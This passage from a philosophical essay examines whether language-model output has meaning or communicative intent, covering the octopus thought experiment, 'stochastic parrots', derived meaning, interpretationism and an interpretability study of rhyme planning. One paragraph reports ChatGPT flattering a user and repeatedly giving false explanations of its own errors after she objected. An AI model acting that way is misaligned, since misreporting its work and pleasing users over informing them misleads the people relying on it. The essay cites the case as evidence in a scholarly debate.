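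If the two arrangements are similar enough, it should be possible to work out which word goes with which picture without being told a single pair. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with sets of N categories. Let X_ij be the similarity of categories i and j according to a vision model, and Y_ij the similarity of two words according to a language model. They searched for the pairing π of pictures with words that minimises

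Σ_ij l(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j))

where l measures how badly two similarities fit. O's vocabulary shows how this works. Coconuts and mangos look fairly alike and neither looks like a nail, so the similarities single out the word "nail" but leave "coconut" and "mango" interchangeable, like "blick" and "dax". Adding "football" might break the tie, because footballs are more like coconuts. Schnaus and colleagues found that the method succeeded for some sets of categories and failed for others.

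Balestriero and LeCun (2026) got further with a newer method in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. In one test, they linked a vision model to the language model Qwen3-8B, using photographs from one half of a collection and captions from the other, so no caption described any of the photographs. They then used the link to label new images. With ten categories to choose from, the label was right 83.4% of the time. With a hundred, the right label was among the top five guesses 47.6% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

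They also proved that averages and correlations cannot determine how to line up the two sets of vectors once both have been rescaled to vary equally in every direction. A perfectly round cloud of points looks the same from every angle. The method works because real clouds are irregular, and the irregularities in the words correspond to those in the pictures.

This is close to Bender and Koller's test with unconnected text and photographs, and it is strong evidence against their claim that the text in that test would carry no information about what speakers refer to. But the captions all described photographs, so the two halves of the collection covered the same sorts of scene, which would not be true of English text in general. With a smaller collection, a smaller Qwen model did barely better than chance. Choosing a label is also easier than counting jumping dogs. The method also needs photographs,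 and O has only the cable, so he could know a great deal about how "coconut" relates to other words and still be unable to identify a coconut.

### GPT-2's failures and current models

In 2019, Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2. One completion included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also prompted it five times with "Three plus five equals". It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with a story that had no answer. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

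Any leading chatbot can now give sensible advice about bears. Progress is easier to measure in mathematics. QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025.

The bear and sum examples have therefore failed as predictions about what LLMs would be able to do. These failures do not refute the thesis about form, for two reasons. One is that the thesis covers only systems trained solely on form, and chatbots have usually undergone RLHF and have often been trained on images too.

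The other is that a system might pass a test without having what the test was meant to detect. Bender and Koller anticipated this for translation, writing that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on translations, it might turn out that accurate translation does not require understanding. That position is consistent. But the octopus example was supposed to show that a lack of meaning would sooner or later show up in what a system says, and each time a defender gives up a test after a model passes it, users can predict less from the thesis.

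The thesis is much less plausible for number words than for "coconut", because the swap argument does not work in arithmetic. If "three" and "five" traded meanings, "three plus three equals six" would be false, and changing the meanings of other number words could not keep all of arithmetic true unless "plus" or "equals" changed too. Numbers also have no appearance that a text could leave out. So a system that reliably gets the relations between numbers right has arguably learned most or all of what number words mean. Consistent with this, Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between a model's score on school mathematics problems and how closely it matched a vision model.

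### Stochastic parrots

By 2021, LLM text had become good enough to need a different explanation. Older programs predicted each word from the previous few, and their text soon stopped making sense. GPT-3, prompted about the Russian mercenary company Wagner, produced a detailed biography of its leader in question-and-answer form. Bender and colleagues call such text only "seemingly coherent" because they hold that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", the phrase Ostertag borrowed.

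Like him, they tie coherence to recognising a writer's intentions. Someone reading a stranger's letter forms a rough picture of the writer and of what the writer expects readers to know, then uses it to fill in what the letter leaves out. LLM text has no writer to picture, so on this view the reader's sense of grasping an implicit meaning is an illusion. Readers can make a similar mistake when a program comes between two people. Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him because they took the program's words for his.

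Bender and colleagues define a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". In the rest of the paper, they discuss costs and bias and urge developers to collect no more data than they can document.

The part about probabilities is true of LLMs, but a system could use probabilities and also represent what it is talking about. "Haphazardly" describes GPT-2's advice about bears better than the work of a model that solves nearly all of a FrontierMath tier. The phrase about meaning depends on the 2020 argument and on a further one, that LLM text cannot be grounded in communicative intent because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". But a system may be able to learn about things its data don't include.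 The data also never included photographs, and Qwen3-8B still learned enough about how things resemble one another for researchers to match its words to pictures.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that LLMs have structured internal states that cause their output, and probably do some implicit planning. This was partly a guess in 2022. Even if it is right, planning a sentence is not enough for Grice, who also required a speaker to intend her audience to recognise what she is trying to do.

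The phrase soon became better known than its definition. Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, recalls following it on social media, at first because linguists rarely get to watch a coinage develop from the start. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the criticism is refuted on some readings and still valid on others. It also reports that Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with Bender, does not count "AI systems" as stochastic parrots. That distinction fits the paper, which is about language models, because a language model is only one part of a chatbot that searches the web and runs code.

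In a footnote to the paper, Bender and colleagues explain why steering an LLM towards a chosen topic or style, which developers could do by 2021, does not give it communicative intent. They suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. They add later that accountability also helps to situate what words mean.

Accountability doesn't work very well as a test for communicative intent. Someone who writes an anonymous leaflet intends to communicate something, even if nobody can hold them to account. And a company could accept legal responsibility for its chatbot's statements without changing any of the model's parameters, which would hardly give the chatbot intentions. Accountability is a better guide to how far readers should trust a text. A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a signed article can write to its author, who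 then has to defend the figure or correct it.

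## Where the arguments agree and differ, and what follows about understanding

Bender and Koller, Bender and colleagues, and Ostertag all hold that readers find more in LLM text than the system put there. In Bender and Koller's story, A makes sense of replies that mean nothing to the octopus. Bender and colleagues think the same happens when people read GPT-3's biography of a mercenary, and Ostertag thinks it happens when scholars read AUTOGEN's introductions. They give much the same explanation, that readers habitually assume a person wrote the text.

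The three texts also warn against misplaced trust, but by different groups of readers. Bender and Koller worry mainly about researchers. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments by relying on cue words, and its score fell to chance when other researchers added questions that negated part of the originals. Bender and colleagues worry about the public. An extremist group could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with posts, so that a new recruit would feel surrounded by like-minded people. Ostertag worries about the readers of scientific journals.

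They agree less about meaning than this suggests. In Bender and Koller's terms, A is right about the conventional meaning of "Cool idea, great job!" and wrong only about the intent behind it, because O is not praising her catapult. Bender and Koller therefore seem to accept that O's words have a conventional meaning. Ostertag cannot accept this about LLM text and still conclude that it has no content.

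### What a system learned and how a text came about

Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent, so intention matters to their argument as well as to Ostertag's. But they ask what a system can learn from its training data, while Ostertag asks how a particular text came about.

Suppose a tourist in Budapest has noticed that people smile when they hear a certain Hungarian sentence. She says it to a shopkeeper, intending him to see that she is being friendly. She has a communicative intention, but she has not learned what the sentence means. Now suppose a robot has spent years sorting fruit while people named each piece. It prints "coconut" in a log whenever it picks up a coconut. Bender and Koller would have little reason to deny that it has learned the word, but Ostertag could still ask whether it intends to tell anybody anything.

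The 2021 paper contains both arguments. Bender and colleagues repeat the 2020 claim about form when they discuss benchmarks. Their main reason for saying that LLM-generated text lacks communicative intent is that the training data did not include sharing thoughts with a listener, and they add "nor does the machine have the ability to do that".

That addition mostly restates the conclusion. The point about the data is also weaker for a chatbot than for GPT-3, because RLHF uses people's reactions to the model's own output. Stone and Stojnić give a better reason for doubt, which takes RLHF into account. A reward model learns what raters tend to prefer, not what the current user believes or has understood. It is also not guaranteed to favour texts that convey any particular message, whereas someone who wants to tell Ben that the shop is shut would not be equally happy to tell him that it is open.

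In his abstract, Ostertag assumes without argument that LLMs have no communicative intentions. By 2025 he had distanced himself from the argument about form, writing that it "oversimplifies the dialectic" to say that LLMs cannot refer because reference cannot come from form. His reason was that the strings in their training data have histories that connect them to things. So a reader could reject Bender and Koller's thesis and still accept Ostertag's.

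The table applies the three positions to four cases. "Stated" marks a verdict the authors give, and "inferred" marks one that seems to follow from their other claims. Ostertag's verdict on the email comes from *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*.

| Case | Ostertag | Bender and Koller | Bender and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An automatic email reply | Stated: it is meaningful, because it goes back to a person with communicative intentions. | Inferred: it expresses the intent of whoever wrote it. The program that sends it understands nothing. | Inferred: it has a person's intent behind it. |
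| The octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" | Inferred: it does not mean that the catapult is a good idea, because O does not intend to say so. | Stated: O does not understand his own reply, and A does all the work of making sense of it. | Inferred: A has the illusion of grasping what O meant. |
| A model trained on images and actions | Inferred: its text is still meaningless unless it has communicative intentions. | Stated for images and records of interaction: it could learn meaning, so far as the data reflect communicative intent. Inferred for its own actions. | Inferred: its text still lacks communicative intent unless it can share thoughts with a listener. |
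| An AI draft that a person checks and adopts | Inferred: the published text can express the editor's intent, but the draft alone had no meaning. | Inferred: the text can express the editor's intent. What the model understands does not change. | Inferred: a person with communicative intent now answers for the text. |

The octopus is an awkward illustration of Ostertag's claim, because O has intentions. He is lonely, and he wants A to believe that B is writing. He hides this intention, so on Grice's account he has not told A that he is B, just as the man who plants a handkerchief has not told the detective anything. But he may also openly intend to be friendly, as the tourist does. In that case he means something by his reply, though not what the English words mean.

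### Meaningful output and understanding

Even if Ostertag is right that LLM text is meaningless, an LLM might still understand what people write to it. Bender and Koller define understanding as working out a speaker's intent, and a listener can do this without saying anything. A patient who cannot speak after a stroke may understand every word her doctor says. Similarly, a model might correctly sort a company's letters into complaints and thanks even if its own prose meant nothing.

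To rule this out, Ostertag's supporters would need a further premise, perhaps that only something with communicative intentions can recognise them in others. Bender and colleagues give this premise a little support when they write that people use the same abilities to produce language and to interpret it. But that is a fact about people, and a machine might be able to do one without the other.

The opposite inference fails too, because a system without understanding can produce meaningful text. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) imagine that a page from a biography of Shakespeare flies into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier understands nothing.

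They extend this idea of derived meaning to sentences that nobody has written before. A simple program that swaps one name for another might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program took the name from human text and kept the sentence's structure. An LLM combines words much more freely, but it still produces intelligible text because it was trained on intelligible text, and it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. The ant's trail in the sand does not depend on human language in this way.

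Lederman and Mahowald think this explanation makes Ostertag's position less attractive, because it accounts for why LLM text seems meaningful without assuming that LLMs have minds. Ostertag can't easily dismiss it, since he already accepts that an automatic email can get its meaning from a person who is not there. But the explanation gives no more reason to think that LLMs understand language than to think that the photocopier does.

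A defender of LLMs therefore has to answer the two arguments separately. Cameras and robot arms might supply what Bender and Koller say is missing from text, but Ostertag's premise that the system has no communicative intentions would be unaffected. Real communicative intentions would answer Ostertag and might partly answer Bender and Koller too, because a system could hardly intend to tell a reader that coconuts are hard without some grasp of what coconuts are. A vaguer intention, like the tourist's, would not help answer Bender and Koller.

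### New names for new things

Stone and Stojnić point out that three claims cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have none. Ostertag rejects the first, Stone and Stojnić reject the second, and other philosophers have questioned the third.

Evidence against the third claim has to be evidence of communicative intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes these from ordinary goals, such as intending to finish a paper tonight, and from what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. An LLM could have goals, or internal states that are about coconuts, without intending a reader to recognise anything.

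Lederman and Mahowald found a possible sign of intentions in the way LLMs introduce names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had called him that, so GPT-4 cannot have inherited the reference as it might inherit the reference of "Obama". In a second version, an LLM draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it using those names, which nobody could have given the parts earlier because they did not exist.

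On standard theories, people introduce a name by intending to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald therefore ask whether some person's intention could explain the new name:

- The developers might intend every name the model produces to refer, much as the maker of a thermometer intends each reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot could introduce a name.
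- RLHF might connect the model's words to people's aims, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without it could do the task too.
- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a program that strings words together at random could produce the same prompt by chance, and they think the name would still refer.
- Readers might give the name its reference, but this would let in too much. Suppose that frogs evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

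A sceptic can defend the view that the user's intentions explain why the name refers. A couple might agree to name their cat after the first noun on a random page of a dictionary. The name refers to the cat because they intend it to, and the dictionary only supplies the word. Similarly, the user who sets GPT-4 the task intends the name to stand for whoever the text describes. She doesn't know who that will be, but the description can pick out Robespierre if its other words have derived meaning. If a random program wrote the prompt, the sceptic can say that the name only seems to refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this kind of response, so "Marion Starlight" is at best weak evidence that GPT-4 had intentions. Ostertag could not use this whole reply, because it relies on the description being meaningful.

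### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and intentions

Lederman and Mahowald also make a more general case based on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use.

Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a bad explanation, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple will want to fall. But if we say that Ann bought coffee because she wanted some, we have a good explanation. It leads us to expect that she will not want more after several cups but may want some tomorrow, which nobody could work out from the atoms in her body.

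Suppose a user tells an LLM that Lu is a professor of French history. The model may then generate answers stating that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Its parameters explain these answers in principle, but a user can predict them much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. This works even when an answer is made up. If the model generates the unsupported claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, a user can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Interpretationists do not require a model to be conscious to have beliefs, but they would deny that it had any if its answers about Lu and everything else contradicted one another.

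Sceptics can reject interpretationism and say that it matters how a system produces its behaviour. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is near that station, and these beliefs lead her to give that answer. An LLM, they argue, has no memories about either place and uses only information about which tokens tend to occur together. An interpretationist would reply that this describes the LLM's mechanism, and that people's behaviour has a mechanism too.

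A sceptic who accepts interpretationism can still reasonably object that a belief about Lu is not a communicative intention. The relevant evidence would be how the model behaves when a reader misunderstands or disagrees. Stone and Stojnić note that when Amanda Guinzburg raised objections in a conversation about her essays, ChatGPT replied with text that seemed to clarify and retract its earlier statements. Yet it kept giving false explanations of what had gone wrong. The hypothesis that it intended to inform her predicts this badly. The hypothesis that it intended to please her does better, and a flatterer does have communicative intentions. But the hypothesis that it produces whatever people tend to rate highly predicts the flattery about as well and is just as easy to use. So the test does not clearly favour communicative intentions here, though it might for a model that kept track of what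 its reader had understood.

### Whether Grice asked for too much

Grice's standard may be too high. A two-year-old who says "want" to her father and points at a cookie communicates well, but she probably does not intend him to recognise her intention and to act partly because he recognises it. Leighton uses this example and cites the philosopher Attah, who argues that strong Gricean assumptions about linguistic competence are empirically untenable. Attah thinks that without those assumptions there is no good reason to suppose that LLMs lack communicative intentions.

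Leighton uses the same sort of example to reach a different conclusion, that LLMs can take part in linguistic practice even though they lack communicative intentions. When an official pronounces a couple married, her words take effect because she holds the right office, whatever she is thinking. Leighton accepts that an LLM does not take responsibility for its claims as a person does, even though it can adjust them when corrected.

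Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer the example of the child because the modest intentions they require do not involve the concept of communication. A child can have such intentions long before she can think about what her father recognises. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that LLMs cannot meet even this lower standard. A network with the same design could learn from protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and they say it could not distinguish which of these its numbers stood for.

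This is not a strong argument. Nerve cells for sight and hearing also send much the same kind of signal, and what a network learns depends on its data as well as its design. Researchers were able to match Qwen3-8B's vectors to photographs, and they could hardly have done so if the model had learned only from proteins. A better reply is that the child wants the cookie and will protest if her father hands her a spoon. It is much less clear what an LLM wants from its reader. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

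### Planning a rhyme

People with intentions often choose a goal and then the steps that lead to it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of the model with parts that are easier to interpret, and used it to find features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to words or ideas.

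The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it write a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" had become active before the model wrote the first word of this line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

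The experiment is good evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can settle on a later word and write towards it. Philosophers often distinguish intentions from mere preferences by commitment, because someone who has formed an intention stops considering options that conflict with it. Stone and Stojnić are not sure that chatbots commit themselves to outcomes in this way, but Claude's choice of words to suit "rabbit" looks like a small commitment of that kind.

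The sceptic can reply that Claude planned a rhyme, which is a matter of form. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, Sita could give the same directions to the university in many different words. Claude's two lines share a rhyme but say different things. A human poet's drafts can differ in the same way, so a poem is not a very good place to look for an intention to inform someone.

Asking the model for directions would make a better experiment. Researchers could suppress the words the model was about to use and see whether it gave the same directions in other words. They could then change the information it had about the reader, for example by telling it that she cannot use stairs, and see whether it planned a different answer. Success at both would suggest that the model was trying to help that reader find her way, though Grice would also ask whether it intended her to recognise this.
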